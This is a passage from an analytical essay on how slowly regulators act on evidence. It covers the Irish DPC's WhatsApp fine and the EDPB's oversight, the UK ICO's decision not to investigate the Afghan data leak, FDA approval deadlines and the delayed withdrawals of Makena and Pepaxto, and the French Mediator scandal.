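In December 2018 the DPC began to investigate whether WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, told people clearly enough what it did with their information. Two years later it circulated a draft proposing a fine of €30 million to €50 million, according to Hunton's *Irish Commissioner Fines WhatsApp €225 Million for GDPR Violations*. Eight authorities objected. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, they included those of France, Germany and the Netherlands.

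The DPC and the objectors could not agree. The Data Protection Commission's *Summary of Decision* (2022) records that the DPC referred the dispute to the Board on 3 June 2021 and that the Board decided on 28 July, 55 days later. The Board instructed the DPC to reassess and increase the fine. It also found infringements that the draft had not included, and one of these, a breach of the GDPR's general principle of transparency, accounted for €90 million of the final €225 million fine. According to Lewis Silkin's *Record €225 million fine imposed by DPC in WhatsApp transparency decision*, WhatsApp got three months to comply instead of six. The DPC announced the fine on 2 September 2021.

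Without that €90 million, the fine would still have been €135 million, or 2.7 times the top of the range the DPC had proposed. So the other authorities thought the conduct the DPC had examined was more serious than it had judged, as well as finding that WhatsApp had done other things wrong. They corrected a response that was too weak, but did little about the delay, since 24 of the 33 months had passed before they saw the draft.

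WhatsApp then challenged the Board's decision in the EU courts. The lower court, the General Court, refused to hear the case, ruling that WhatsApp could not challenge the decision directly. The Court of Justice set this ruling aside on 10 February 2026 and sent the case back, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P* (2026). Until then, a company whose fine had risen on the Board's instructions could contest it only through the national courts. WhatsApp had a reasonable case for direct access, although its description of the Board as an "unelected authority", quoted in The Irish Times' *WhatsApp wins right to challenge €225m Irish privacy fine* (2026), would apply equally to the DPC. More than four years after the fine, the General Court still had to consider whether WhatsApp had broken the law.

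### Whether the Board can order a wider investigation

A regulator can also avoid a difficult question by defining its inquiry narrowly. In 2018 the Austrian campaign group noyb complained about Meta's use of personal data for targeted advertising on Facebook and Instagram, and about WhatsApp's use of data. The DPC eventually found that the companies had no valid legal basis for some of this, but it had not investigated whether they were also using "special category" data, such as data about health, religion or sexual orientation. On 5 December 2022 the Board ordered the DPC to open new investigations into this and issue new draft decisions.

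The DPC sued the Board, arguing that the Board could settle disputes about a draft but not require a national authority to investigate additional issues. The EU's General Court rejected this argument in *Data Protection Commission v European Data Protection Board* on 29 January 2025. It held that an objection may concern the scope of an investigation, since too narrow an inquiry can lead to a wrong decision. The Board may therefore order the lead authority to widen its inquiry or begin a new one. The court dismissed the case and ordered the DPC to pay costs. In its annual report, the DPC listed the proceedings as concluded and recorded no appeal.

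The ruling matters for misplaced intervention because it lets fellow regulators correct what a regulator chose to investigate as well as what it concluded. The DPC's concern had some basis, though. The authorities that vote for a wider investigation do not have to staff it, and an order about one company may delay the DPC's work on another. The order also did not speed up this case. More than six years after the complaints, the court had established only that the Board was entitled to demand the investigation.

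### Supervision by the European Commission

The European Commission cannot tell the DPC how to run a case, because the GDPR makes national authorities independent. It can take Ireland to court for failing to apply EU law, but it has wide discretion over whether to do so. In January 2022 the ICCL therefore complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, that the Commission lacked the information to know whether Ireland was applying the GDPR. The Commission called such criticism "unfounded", according to RTÉ's *EU Commission rejects criticism of GDPR monitoring in Ireland*.

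Emily O'Reilly, then the European Ombudsman, could examine only what the Commission knew about the DPC's work, not the work itself. In her *Decision on whether the European Commission collects sufficient information*, dated 19 December 2022, she listed the basic facts she would expect it to hold: how many cross-border cases went to Ireland, how long each step took and what the DPC did about them. During the inquiry the Commission disclosed that it received a confidential overview of the DPC's large inquiries roughly every two months. O'Reilly found this appropriate, and wrote that without it she would have had "serious doubts" about the Commission's information. She suggested a standard table with the dates of the key steps in each case, and asked the Commission to publish as much as it could about the overview.

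In January 2023 the European Commission extended the two-monthly reports to every member state. National regulators would have to list the main procedural steps in each large case and the action they had taken (Engadget, *EU vows to get tougher on Big Tech privacy violations*). The DPC replied that it had been reporting to the Board since 2019 (The Irish Times, *Data regulators told to provide regular reports on big tech investigations*, 2023). The ICCL (2023) welcomed the change but complained to the Ombudsman again in April, because the European Commission would not collect the same information for the GDPR's first 56 months, when much of the delay had built up.

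These reports make it harder for a case to sit untouched, because a blank row would appear every two months. But they are confidential, so the public cannot use them to calculate a response lag. Only the Commission can act on them, and it has been reluctant to criticise national authorities. In a 2021 briefing note, its officials reminded the responsible commissioner of an earlier statement that "pointing the finger" at individual authorities was not constructive.

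The EU responded more forcefully to distrust of Ireland in its later laws. The Digital Services Act of 2022, which regulates online platforms, gave the European Commission a much larger part in supervising the biggest companies. Margrethe Vestager, a Commission vice-president, attributed this to distrust of Ireland as an enforcer. The EU also put the Commission's AI Office in charge of supervising the most capable AI models. The DPC kept its existing role, but its record helped persuade the EU not to give national regulators the same role again.

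### Lawsuits over silence, and deadlines

Individuals can challenge a silent authority themselves, without the Commission or the Ombudsman. Under Article 78 of the GDPR, a person who has complained can go to court if the competent authority does not handle the complaint, or does not report on its progress or outcome within three months. They must sue in the authority's own country, so an Austrian has to sue the DPC in Ireland.

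The right is limited. An authority can meet the three-month rule with a letter saying that its work continues, and a complainant who thinks the work is too slow must then show that the authority is not really handling the complaint. Going to court is also expensive. In 2023 noyb asked the Irish High Court to review the DPC's alleged failure to investigate further issues in noyb's complaints about Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. On 16 January 2025 noyb withdrew the case and agreed to pay part of the DPC's costs. Thirteen days later, the General Court upheld the Board's power to order wider investigations.

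In April 2025 the High Court rejected another attempt to widen an inquiry. An employee of the Irish health service had complained to the DPC about a cyberattack that exposed private information on his work phone, and later argued that it should also have examined his work-related data. The court held that his original complaint did not cover that data, and he has appealed. Fellow regulators can therefore have an inquiry widened on grounds that may fail when the complainant raises them.

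Regulation 2025/2518, published on 12 December 2025, now gives EU data protection authorities 15 months to complete a cross-border investigation, with a possible 12-month extension for particularly complex cases. McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement* reports a 12-month limit for simpler cases. The regulation also lets authorities resolve some complaints early. The European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules* describes a shared electronic file that would give other authorities more information for their objections. Such a file could help with the weakness in the WhatsApp case, where the other authorities saw the draft after two years.

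If the limits had applied earlier, the DPC would have needed an extension for the two years it spent on the WhatsApp draft. The Google inquiry, at 79 months, would have taken almost three times the longest period allowed. But the regulation covers only cases that begin after 2 April 2027, as Matheson's *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement* notes, so the 53 cross-border inquiries open at the end of 2025 are exempt. Purely domestic cases are also exempt, including the three slow Irish ones in the table.

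A deadline removes much of the argument about when a lag started and how long is too long, and gives courts a definite standard to apply. It may also encourage authorities to define their inquiries narrowly so that they finish on time. The Board can guard against that by ordering a wider investigation, provided the other authorities notice what is missing.

### The UK Information Commissioner and the Afghan leak

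The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces a similar data protection law, but it left the Board when the UK left the EU. Even if it had stayed, the other regulators could not have voted on its most disputed recent decision, because that decision concerned a public body's official use of data, which the GDPR leaves to the body's own national authority.

In 2022 the Ministry of Defence leaked a spreadsheet about Afghans who had applied to move to the UK, many of them in danger from the Taliban because they had worked with British forces. According to *How Exposed?* (Erdos, 2025), the spreadsheet had some 33,000 lines and almost 100,000 people were at risk, including family members. The ministry told the ICO about the leak on 17 August 2023. The government obtained a superinjunction, a court order that bans publication of the facts and any mention of the order itself. Almost nobody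 outside government learned of the leak until a court lifted the order in July 2025.

The ICO decided on 5 December 2023, 110 days after the ministry's warning, that it was not "in a position to independently investigate the incident". Erdos, a data protection scholar, reports that Stephen Bonner, a deputy commissioner, made the decision after apparently just one further meeting with the ministry. Bonner briefed the Information Commissioner, John Edwards, "at a high level", and Edwards does not seem to have asked for more. Erdos also criticises the ICO for not asking the court to vary the superinjunction if the order was an obstacle.

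After the leak became public, the ICO said that the ministry's own investigation had led to the necessary steps and that no further action was required. IDM's *No Action Despite "Catastrophic" UK Afghan Data Breach* noted that the ICO had fined the same ministry £350,000 over a 2021 leak that affected 265 Afghans.

On 21 October 2025 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned Edwards. Its chair asked, "why did you choose not to formally investigate?" He answered that secrecy rules and a shortage of security-vetted staff had made an investigation impractical. He also said that a government inquiry had already identified the causes and that the ICO could achieve more by helping ministries raise their standards. He conceded only that the ICO's public explanation in July "could have been better" (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025, *Afghan data breach probe would have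 been impractical, UK watchdog tells lawmakers*).

Some of this is persuasive. A fine would have moved money from one part of government to another, and an investigation might have distracted officials who were trying to get people to safety. The way the ICO reached its decision is harder to defend. According to Arab News, Edwards told the MPs that the ICO had relied on the ministry's "honesty", so it accepted the assurances of the body it was meant to check, as the Legal Services Board had with the solicitors' regulator. The Independent reported that the ICO took no notes of the decision at the time and blamed the classification of the information. Governments routinely keep classified records, though. The ICO also gave limited resources as a reason without calculating what an investigation would have cost, according to MLex's *UK's ICO made no calculations in decision not to enforce*.

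The committee could expose these gaps but not fill them. Without notes, the MPs had to rely on officials' memories of a decision almost two years old. They had no power to order an investigation, and unlike the objectors in the WhatsApp case, they had not seen the decision before it took effect. Campaign groups asked Parliament to open an inquiry into the ICO itself, according to MLex's *UK lawmakers should probe information watchdog after Afghan breach, groups say*. In a letter to the committee's chair in July 2025, Edwards had promised to keep the case under review and said he might reconsider if new information came to light, but the ICO is unlikely to receive much new information about a secret leak unless it looks for it.

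## The US drug regulator: blamed for slow approvals and for slow withdrawals

EU data protection authorities will start working to fixed deadlines in 2027. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had fixed deadlines since 1992 for deciding whether companies may sell a new drug, so researchers have had time to study the effects. The FDA has no deadline for taking a drug off the market, and some drugs have stayed on sale for years after the trial meant to confirm their benefit failed.

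### Two kinds of error

A drug regulator can let patients take a harmful or useless drug, either by approving it or by leaving it on sale after evidence emerges against it. It can also keep a good drug from people who need it. Response lag can affect both approvals and withdrawals, since the FDA may have enough evidence for either long before it acts.

The best-known example of a dangerous drug is thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. Doctors in Europe prescribed it widely, but Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, delayed its approval in the United States because reports of nerve damage worried her. The link with birth defects emerged during the delay. President Kennedy later gave Kelsey the government's highest service award, according to *New Rules for New Drugs*, an article on the history of drug regulation.

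Officials seldom get blamed for delaying a good drug. Suppose a new heart drug would save one in every 100 patients, and 100,000 people a year would take it. A year's delay would lead to 1,000 more deaths, but no doctor could tell which of the patients who died of heart disease the drug would have saved. Thalidomide's victims, by contrast, could be photographed, and their parents could sue. An official who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to ask for one more study.

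Most patients never hear about the drug they are missing, but the imbalance is smaller when they know that a promising one exists. In the 1980s, for example, people with AIDS followed trials of experimental treatments closely and protested outside the FDA's headquarters.

### The "drug lag"

In 1962, after thalidomide, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. By the 1970s critics were complaining of a "drug lag". The pharmacologists William Wardell and Louis Lasagna compared the United States with Britain over the decade that began in 1962. Of 180 new drugs introduced in the two countries, just 21 were initially available only in the US, according to Time's *The Drug Lag*. The magazine also reported that the average cost of introducing a drug had risen from $1.3 million in 1968 to $10.5 million.

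The economist Sam Peltzman published the first serious cost-benefit study of the FDA in 1973. Later critics have built on his work. One of their essays, *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), argues that the agency's requirements cause more deaths than they prevent.

Defenders of the FDA disputed the size of the effect, arguing that a simple count of new drugs gives a slightly altered sedative the same weight as a breakthrough, and that companies were also finding fewer new drugs in other countries. Even *Deadly Overcaution*, a critical essay from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, concedes that much clinical testing would take place without the FDA. The critics' comparisons of single diseases are harder to answer. The Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies* reports that between 1963 and 1973 the FDA approved no new drugs for high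 blood pressure, while Britain continued to get them. High blood pressure causes strokes, so some Americans probably died for lack of those drugs.

A drug's benefits also affect how much danger a regulator should accept. Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, an article from the time of the dispute, quotes an FDA lawyer as saying, "If thalidomide cured leukemia, it would be on the market today". Counting approvals or side effects alone could not settle the drug-lag argument.

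The FDA was also accused of being too willing to approve drugs. At a congressional hearing in August 1974, several of its reviewers said that managers had pressed them to approve drugs the reviewers considered ineffective or unsafe, according to a former official's oral history published by the FDA.

Critics still accuse the FDA of excessive caution. In *Blocking Breakthroughs* (2026), the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a campaign group, complains that the FDA rejects drugs because a company used historical data, ran its trial in a single region or had minor manufacturing problems. A 2026 review of published studies, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, gives the charge of caution some support. It found that the FDA usually follows its outside advisers' recommendations, but is usually more cautious than they are when it disagrees.

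### Fees in return for deadlines

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies a fee for reviewing their applications. In return, the agency promised to decide most applications within a fixed period. Congress shortened the period for standard reviews to 10 months in 1997 and kept it at six months for priority drugs, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). The FDA aims to decide 90 per cent of applications on time and reports its results to Congress every year. The law expires every five years unless Congress renews it.

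The law does not require the FDA to meet the target. But fees covered about half of the $680 million it planned to spend on new drug reviews in 2008, so officials had good reason to keep Congress and the industry satisfied. In Bovens's terms, the legislators are a forum that asks the same question every year, even without a scandal, and can impose a serious consequence.

The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The fees also paid for more reviewers, so the deadlines do not account for the whole drop. Critics of the 1992 law warned that the FDA would come to depend on the companies it regulates. Companies do not choose their reviewers, but they help negotiate the targets and have no reason to ask for one on withdrawals.

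### Drugs approved just before the deadline

In 2008 Daniel Carpenter of Harvard University, the medical professor Jerry Avorn and the medical student Evan James Zucker published a study of the deadlines' effects. They compared the pattern of approval times before and after the 1992 law, using every drug with a new active ingredient that the FDA had reviewed between 1950 and 2004. Once the deadlines existed, approvals clustered shortly before them.

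The researchers then asked whether those drugs had more safety problems later. They counted a drug as having a severe problem if it left the market or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious label warning. In the first version of the study, published in March, 14 per cent of the drugs approved near a deadline had a severe problem, compared with 3 per cent of the others.

The FDA challenged the data, and Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five black box warnings, but said the agency's own records had missed "a whole bunch". He released the raw data and a 151-page memo. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures for drugs approved from 1993 to 2005. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15 per cent had a severe problem, compared with 5 per cent of 226 others. The corrected rate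 was therefore three times as high for drugs approved near a deadline, down from nearly five times as high before the correction.

In absolute numbers, that is about 13 drugs against 11. The result is unlikely to be chance, but it depends on classifying each drug correctly, and it does not prove that haste caused the problems. Reviewers probably finish the easy applications early, so drugs with worrying data would tend to pile up before the deadline even if nobody rushed. The bunching before deadlines is better evidence of pressure, because it began only after the FDA had promised to meet them.

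Under the newer Commissioner's National Priority Voucher programme, the FDA aims to review selected drugs in one or two months instead of 10 to 12, according to Singh (2026), in *FDA Shows Caution, Delays Trump-Backed Fast-Track Drugs Over Risks*. By January 2026 the pilot included 16 drugs, and the agency had postponed several decisions after its scientists raised concerns. One was on Sanofi's diabetes drug Tzield, for which the reported problems included two seizures and a death, according to BioSpace's *FDA delays decision for Lilly's obesity pill orforglipron*. It is reassuring that reviewers got more time, but officials had set the target dates themselves and could move them without breaking a promise to Congress.

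### Accelerated approval

For some diseases, it takes years to find out whether a drug helps people live longer or better, and seriously ill patients may not have that long. Since 1992 the FDA has been able to approve drugs for serious conditions on less direct evidence, through a route called accelerated approval. The company must show that the drug affects either a surrogate endpoint (a measurement such as tumour size) or an intermediate result that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, typically while the drug is already on sale. If that trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

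The arrangement gives patients early access, but it also gives companies a reason to delay the follow-up trial. A company earns money from the drug while its benefit remains unconfirmed, and may lose the product if the trial fails. Many companies do finish their trials. *Makena Withdrawal?* (Brennan, 2019) reports a review by FDA officials, which found that 55 per cent of the cancer treatments approved this way over 25 years had gone on to demonstrate a benefit. Other companies never finish. In 2016, for example, the FDA withdrew approval of the fertility drug Luveris because its maker had not completed the required study.

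### Makena: four years from failed trial to withdrawal

On 3 February 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a hormone injection intended to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one. In a US trial, fewer of the women who received it gave birth before 37 weeks. That trial was not designed to show whether their babies were healthier, so the FDA required a larger one to find out.

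The larger trial had begun in November 2009 and eventually enrolled more than 1,700 women, mostly in Russia and Ukraine. The FDA had expected the first of the company's two follow-up studies by 2016 and later allowed two more years. The last patient visit was in October 2018. Amag Pharmaceuticals, which had bought Makena in 2014 for $675 million, took in more than $1 billion from the drug while the trial was running.

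In March 2019 Amag announced that the trial had failed. Makena had not reduced births before 35 weeks or made the babies healthier. The account of what followed is based on Brennan and on *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing* (2023) by Witten, the FDA official who ran the hearing.

| Date | Step | Months since the failure became public |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Amag announces the result | 0 |
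| October 2019 | Outside advisers vote 9 to 7 for withdrawal | 7 |
| October 2020 | The FDA's drug centre proposes withdrawal, and the company asks for a hearing | 19 |
| August 2021 | The FDA grants the hearing | 29 |
| October 2022 | The hearing takes place | 43 |
| April 2023 | The FDA withdraws Makena and its generic copies | 49 |

The response lag is therefore just over four years. The FDA could not have acted on the failed trial before the result arrived, but it could have insisted that the trial finish on its original date. If the trial had ended in 2016, the FDA might have withdrawn Makena years sooner, even at the same slow pace. Because the lag is measured from the trial result, it understates how long patients waited.

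The company's right to a hearing explains only part of the delay. The drug centre took 19 months to propose withdrawal, though it needed nobody's permission to do so. The company asked for a hearing within nine days of the proposal and submitted its evidence in about two months, but the FDA then took more than eight months to grant the hearing. Preparing for the three-day hearing took another 14 months. Witten describes disputes over documents, negotiations about the questions and a search for suitable committee members. Janet Woodcock, the acting commissioner, had stepped aside because of her earlier involvement in the matter, so the chief scientist had to take her place.

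The case for withdrawing Makena was less clear in 2019 than it looks now. Five of the six committee members who practised obstetrics wanted to keep the drug available and run another trial. Covis Pharma, which acquired Amag during the proceedings, argued that the women in the failed trial had been at lower risk than those in the first one. The FDA's drug centre looked for a group of women who had benefited, including by race and risk, and found none. In October 2022 the advisers voted 15 to 0 that the trial had not confirmed a benefit for babies, and 13 to 1, with one abstention, that the available evidence did not show Makena worked for its approved purpose.

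No other drug was approved to prevent premature birth, which made officials reluctant to act. The failed trial had also shown no increase in fetal or early infant deaths, so the harm to patients was mainly unnecessary injections, false hope and lost money. These harms are real, but people rarely campaign over them, so the victims of this delay went nearly as unnoticed as those of the drug lag.

### Aduhelm and its investigators

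The FDA's approval of Aduhelm, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, in June 2021 drew far more attention. The FDA accepted the drug's ability to clear a protein called amyloid from the brain as a sign of likely benefit, although its outside advisers had voted against approval. It gave Biogen nine years to complete the trial meant to confirm that benefit, according to *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents*.

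In December 2022, after an 18-month investigation, staff of two committees of the House of Representatives reported that the FDA had considered Aduhelm under its ordinary standard for nine months, then switched to accelerated approval after about three weeks of further review. They also criticised the agency for failing to record all its contacts with Biogen properly. The committees could not reverse the approval, but they could obtain internal documents from both the FDA and Biogen, which made their account hard to dispute.

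Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, did more than the FDA to limit the use of Aduhelm. In 2022 it refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024, so the FDA never had to decide whether to withdraw it.

The health department's inspector general had started a separate review in August 2021. According to RAPS's *OIG raises concerns about accelerated approval pathway*, the reasons included alleged scientific disputes inside the FDA and an allegedly "inappropriately close relationship" with the industry. No law required this review, although one does require a review after a costly bank failure. The Aduhelm scandal prompted it, while Makena had not prompted a similar review in ten years.

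### The inspector general's audits

In September 2022 the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, published *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*. The report examined all 278 drug applications that had received accelerated approval from the FDA's drug centre between 1992 and the end of 2021. Of these, 104 still had an unfinished confirmatory trial. In 35 of the 104, at least one trial had passed its original completion date, and four applications had trials between five and nearly 12 years late.

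The 35 approvals with late trials are a third of the unfinished cases but only about 13 per cent of all the approvals. Even so, Medicare and Medicaid, which insures people on low incomes, spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on the 18 drugs involved. Public insurers therefore have a strong financial interest in timely trials, although they do not take part when the FDA and the industry negotiate deadlines.

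Companies had some legitimate reasons for late follow-up trials. Medical Economics' *FDA accelerates drug approvals, but then some follow-up trials lag* mentions two common ones, changes in the standard treatment and changes in the drug's ownership. A better treatment can make a trial's design obsolete before the trial finishes. A change of ownership is a weaker excuse, because the new company gets the drug's revenue along with the duty to run the trial.

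The auditors also found that 13 per cent of all accelerated approvals had been withdrawn, and that half of those withdrawals had happened since January 2021. The increase came without the FDA gaining any new power. The agency can persuade a company to give up an approval voluntarily, and public attention probably helped.

The HHS Office of Inspector General's second audit, *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (January 2025), examined 24 drugs in detail. The auditors had concerns about three, all of which the FDA had approved despite objections from its own reviewers, its advisers or both. For two of them, the FDA had relied on analyses that were not in the company's original plan, which makes it easier to find a benefit by chance. The file for one drug seemed to be missing records of some meetings with the company. Besides Aduhelm, the three included a Sarepta Therapeutics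 treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, according to Fierce Pharma's *Government watchdog recommends tweaks to FDA accelerated approval program*.

BioCentury's *HHS OIG highlights flaws in three accelerated approvals* (2025) reported that the auditors found no malfeasance and no systemic problem. Three approvals with flaws out of 24 are too few to support an estimate for the whole programme, but the audit suggests that Aduhelm was unusual.

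The inspector general recommended that the FDA keep better records of its meetings with companies and define which applications must go to its accelerated approval council, an internal group of senior officials. The FDA agreed to the first but refused the second, which would have limited its discretion. The inspector general could not force the FDA to adopt the second, and closed both recommendations on 18 May 2026, the first as implemented and the second as unimplemented.

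### The powers of December 2022

Congress gave the FDA new powers on 29 December 2022. The agency can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, and companies must report on the trial's progress every six months, according to RAPS.

The law also replaced the kind of hearing that had delayed the Makena decision. The FDA must now give the company notice and an explanation, a meeting with the commissioner or someone the commissioner chooses, and a chance to appeal in writing. Anyone the commissioner chooses must not have worked on the proposal or report to anyone who did. The public can comment. The company can ask for an advisory committee only if none has already considered the matter. The new procedure did not apply to Makena because the FDA had already proposed its withdrawal in 2020.

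The FDA first used the procedure on Pepaxto, a drug for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and withdrew it 231 days after proposing to do so. Tobolowsky and Butler (2024), in *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval*, compare this with 30 months for Makena and 11 months for Avastin, whose approval for breast cancer the FDA revoked in 2011. At that point, these were the only three accelerated approvals the FDA had withdrawn by formal decision.

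The whole response lag was much longer than 231 days. The FDA's *Final Decision on the Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Pepaxto* (2024) records that the agency received the results of the confirmatory trial on 7 May 2021. Median survival was about five months shorter on Pepaxto than on the comparison drug. The estimated risk of death was 10 per cent higher, with a range from 15 per cent lower to 44 per cent higher, so the trial could not prove harm, but it had not shown a benefit either.

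The FDA warned doctors and patients within 12 weeks. It then cancelled an advisory meeting planned for October 2021 because the company had asked to withdraw the drug. The company changed its mind in January 2022. The advisers met in September 2022 and voted 14 to 2 that the drug's benefits did not justify its risks, and the drug centre took another nine and a half months to propose withdrawal. The final decision came more than 33 months after the results. The new procedure shortened only the last part of that period.

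The decision, the only step without a deadline, took up more than 60 per cent of the "expedited" procedure. The company had 15 business days to say whether it would appeal and took 13. It had 30 days to file the appeal and took 28. Peter Marks, the official deciding the case, gave the drug centre until 8 September 2023 to respond, and it responded that day. The meeting followed on 2 October. No deadline applied after that, and Marks issued the decision 144 days later.

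Marks credited the structure for the speed. "All of the parties involved knew what needed to happen at the right times," he said, as quoted in the Pink Sheet's *New Accelerated Approval Withdrawal Process More Streamlined, Marks Says*. But the law contains no specific timelines for the withdrawal steps, as AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal* pointed out. The FDA itself set the deadlines in the Pepaxto case.

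### Drugs outside the new procedure

The 2022 powers cover only accelerated approvals. Tavneos, a treatment for a group of rare autoimmune diseases, received an ordinary approval in 2021, even though FDA experts had argued against it, one of them citing "limited safety data". The FDA told the manufacturer to study the drug's safety in 300 patients. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports that the company had enrolled 21 by the autumn of 2025.

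Meanwhile, with the safety study overdue, the FDA identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug had possibly or probably caused. Liver damage was one of the risks the study was supposed to measure, so the FDA learned about the danger from patients who were already ill. In April 2026 it proposed to withdraw the approval. The EU formally ended its own authorisation in August, after its regulators had found "serious breaches" of protocol in the main trial (Kansteiner 2026, *Tavneos trial flagged for 'serious breaches' of protocol*).

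The FDA has met its approval targets partly because companies with money at stake track the deadlines and Congress receives the figures every year. It has no comparable target for withdrawals, and nobody with the industry's influence is waiting for a drug to be withdrawn. Congress could set a deadline for withdrawal decisions, counted from the date a company reports a failed trial or misses the due date for a required study. It could also make the FDA publish how many of those cases it decided on time, alongside its approval figures.

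Such a deadline could repeat the side effects that Carpenter's team suspected. Officials might withdraw a useful drug on weak evidence, or keep a useless one because that takes less work to justify. This could happen in close cases such as Makena, where the first vote was 9 to 7. The risk would be smaller if the FDA could meet the deadline by deciding to keep a drug on sale while the company runs a second trial, provided it published its reasons and a date for the trial's result.

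## Mediator: a drug agency judged in court

Makena stayed on sale in the United States for four years after its confirmatory trial failed. In France, Mediator stayed on sale for more than ten years after the drug agency had enough evidence to withdraw it. French courts later held the state liable to patients harmed in those years and convicted the agency of manslaughter through negligence.

The French company Servier launched Mediator in September 1976 as an aid to dieting for people with high blood fats, or with diabetes and excess weight. The body turns Mediator's active ingredient, benfluorex, into norfenfluramine, a strong appetite suppressant. It also makes norfenfluramine from the fenfluramines, two slimming drugs that Servier sold as Pondéral and Isoméride. The fenfluramines can damage heart valves and cause pulmonary arterial hypertension, a rare and deadly disease of the lung arteries.

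### Fourteen years of warnings

Mediator's generic name, benfluorex, was the first clue to what kind of drug it was. The World Health Organization gives names ending in "-orex" to appetite suppressants, and Servier, the manufacturer, tried and failed to have this one changed. *Enquête sur le MEDIATOR* (Bensadon, Marie and Morelle, 2011), a report for the French government's social affairs inspectorate (IGAS), reconstructs what followed and is the source for most of the dates below.

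| Date | Warning | Response in France |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | An international study links appetite suppressants, especially the fenfluramines, to pulmonary hypertension | The agency restricts the fenfluramines but not Mediator, and opens an informal inquiry into Mediator |
| 1997–98 | Doctors at the national health insurer, among others, warn that people are using Mediator to lose weight | The agency does not pass the warnings to its drug-safety committees |
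| September 1998 | Italy's regulator asks its European counterparts to examine benfluorex | Years of discussion, and a plan for a company study that apparently never took place |
| February–June 1999 | Doctors report one case of heart valve damage and one of pulmonary hypertension | The national drug-safety commission discusses Mediator on 7 July under "any other business" |
| 2003–05 | Spain reports a valve case, and Mediator leaves the Spanish and Italian markets | The commission asks for more studies |
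| March 2007 | The commission asks for a reassessment, and some members think the risks outweigh the benefits | The agency removes one of the two approved uses |
| 2009 | Servier's own trial and a hospital study in Brest both point to valve damage | The commission decides in July to wait for more results, and the agency suspends Mediator from 30 November |

In 1995 the health ministry banned pharmacists from putting benfluorex in the medicines they mixed themselves because it was an appetite suppressant, but the drug agency let Servier keep selling it as a pill because the agency did not classify it as an appetite suppressant.

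The agency also spent years on the wrong question, arguing with Servier about whether Mediator helped treat diabetes while many patients were taking it to lose weight. When it withdrew approval for treating high blood fats in 2007, it did not alert doctors, and about 70 per cent of prescriptions then fell outside the approved use.

The withdrawals abroad were a less clear signal than they look now. Servier asked to withdraw the drug in Spain and Italy, so no foreign regulator had formally banned it. Still, according to *Drug-Induced- or Rheumatic- Valvular Heart Disease in Patients Exposed to Benfluorex?*, benfluorex was on sale only in France, Portugal and Cyprus from 2006, and that alone might have made the French agency ask why.

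### How many people died

In November 2010 the agency estimated that Mediator had caused about 500 deaths (Lloyd Parry, *Diabetes drug may have killed 500 in France*, 2010). Fournier and Zureik later put the toll at about 1,300 deaths and 3,100 hospital admissions (Medical Xpress, *'Fen-phen' derived drug responsible for thousands of hospitalizations and deaths in France*, 2012). In a second report, IGAS (2011) estimated 500 to 2,000 deaths.

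These figures are extrapolations. Researchers at the national health insurer had found that diabetics on Mediator were about three times as likely as other diabetics to be hospitalised for valve disease. Fournier and Zureik applied this result to everyone who took the drug between 1976 and 2009, then assumed that 43 per cent of the patients hospitalised because of Mediator had died of it.

Deltour, Coste and Tupinon-Mathieu (2012), all of whom worked for Servier, disputed that last assumption in *Letter to the Editor*. They fairly pointed out that the same source also gave a figure of 26 per cent, which would cut the total to about 800 deaths. They also proposed 7.7 per cent, the share of the insurer's own hospital cases that had ended in death, which would give about 240. That figure is probably too low, because the insurer followed those patients only from 2006 to 2009 and a damaged valve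 can kill much later.

A statistical estimate of how many people a drug killed cannot show which patients they were. Hill (2011), in *Mortalité attribuable au benfluorex (Mediator®)*, distinguishes how many deaths a drug caused across a population from whether it harmed a particular patient, and compensation depends on the second question. By 31 July 2026, experts at France's medical compensation office had examined 9,800 claims and linked 3,997 of them to Mediator, according to Servier (2026).

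### Six weeks of investigation

On 29 November 2010, 13 days after the agency announced its estimate of deaths, the health minister asked IGAS to investigate. The three inspectors held about 100 interviews, read files covering 40 years and delivered their report in mid-January. By comparison, Gloster's investigation of the FCA took 18 months. To finish that quickly, the inspectors left the number of deaths unsettled, and they warned against generalising hastily from one drug.

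Bensadon and colleagues put most of the blame on Servier, which they said had "anaesthetised" the officials who dealt with it. They also found the agency inexplicably tolerant of a drug with little benefit, and concluded that it should have withdrawn Mediator in 1999. In June of that year, the agency's drug-safety unit wrote to the head of drug evaluation, connecting the two new cases with the fenfluramines. The inspectors found no reply. The unit then left the valve case out of the papers for the July commission and rated the link to Mediator as doubtful without asking for the patient's full file.

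The agency's leaders did not understand the problem. In April 2006 its director general wrongly told the national auditors, in a signed letter, that Mediator was already off the market. The inspectors described an overworked agency that made 80,000 decisions a year and feared lawsuits from drug companies. A representative of the industry's trade association sat on its commissions, and at least two of its most senior officials formed financial ties with Servier after leaving.

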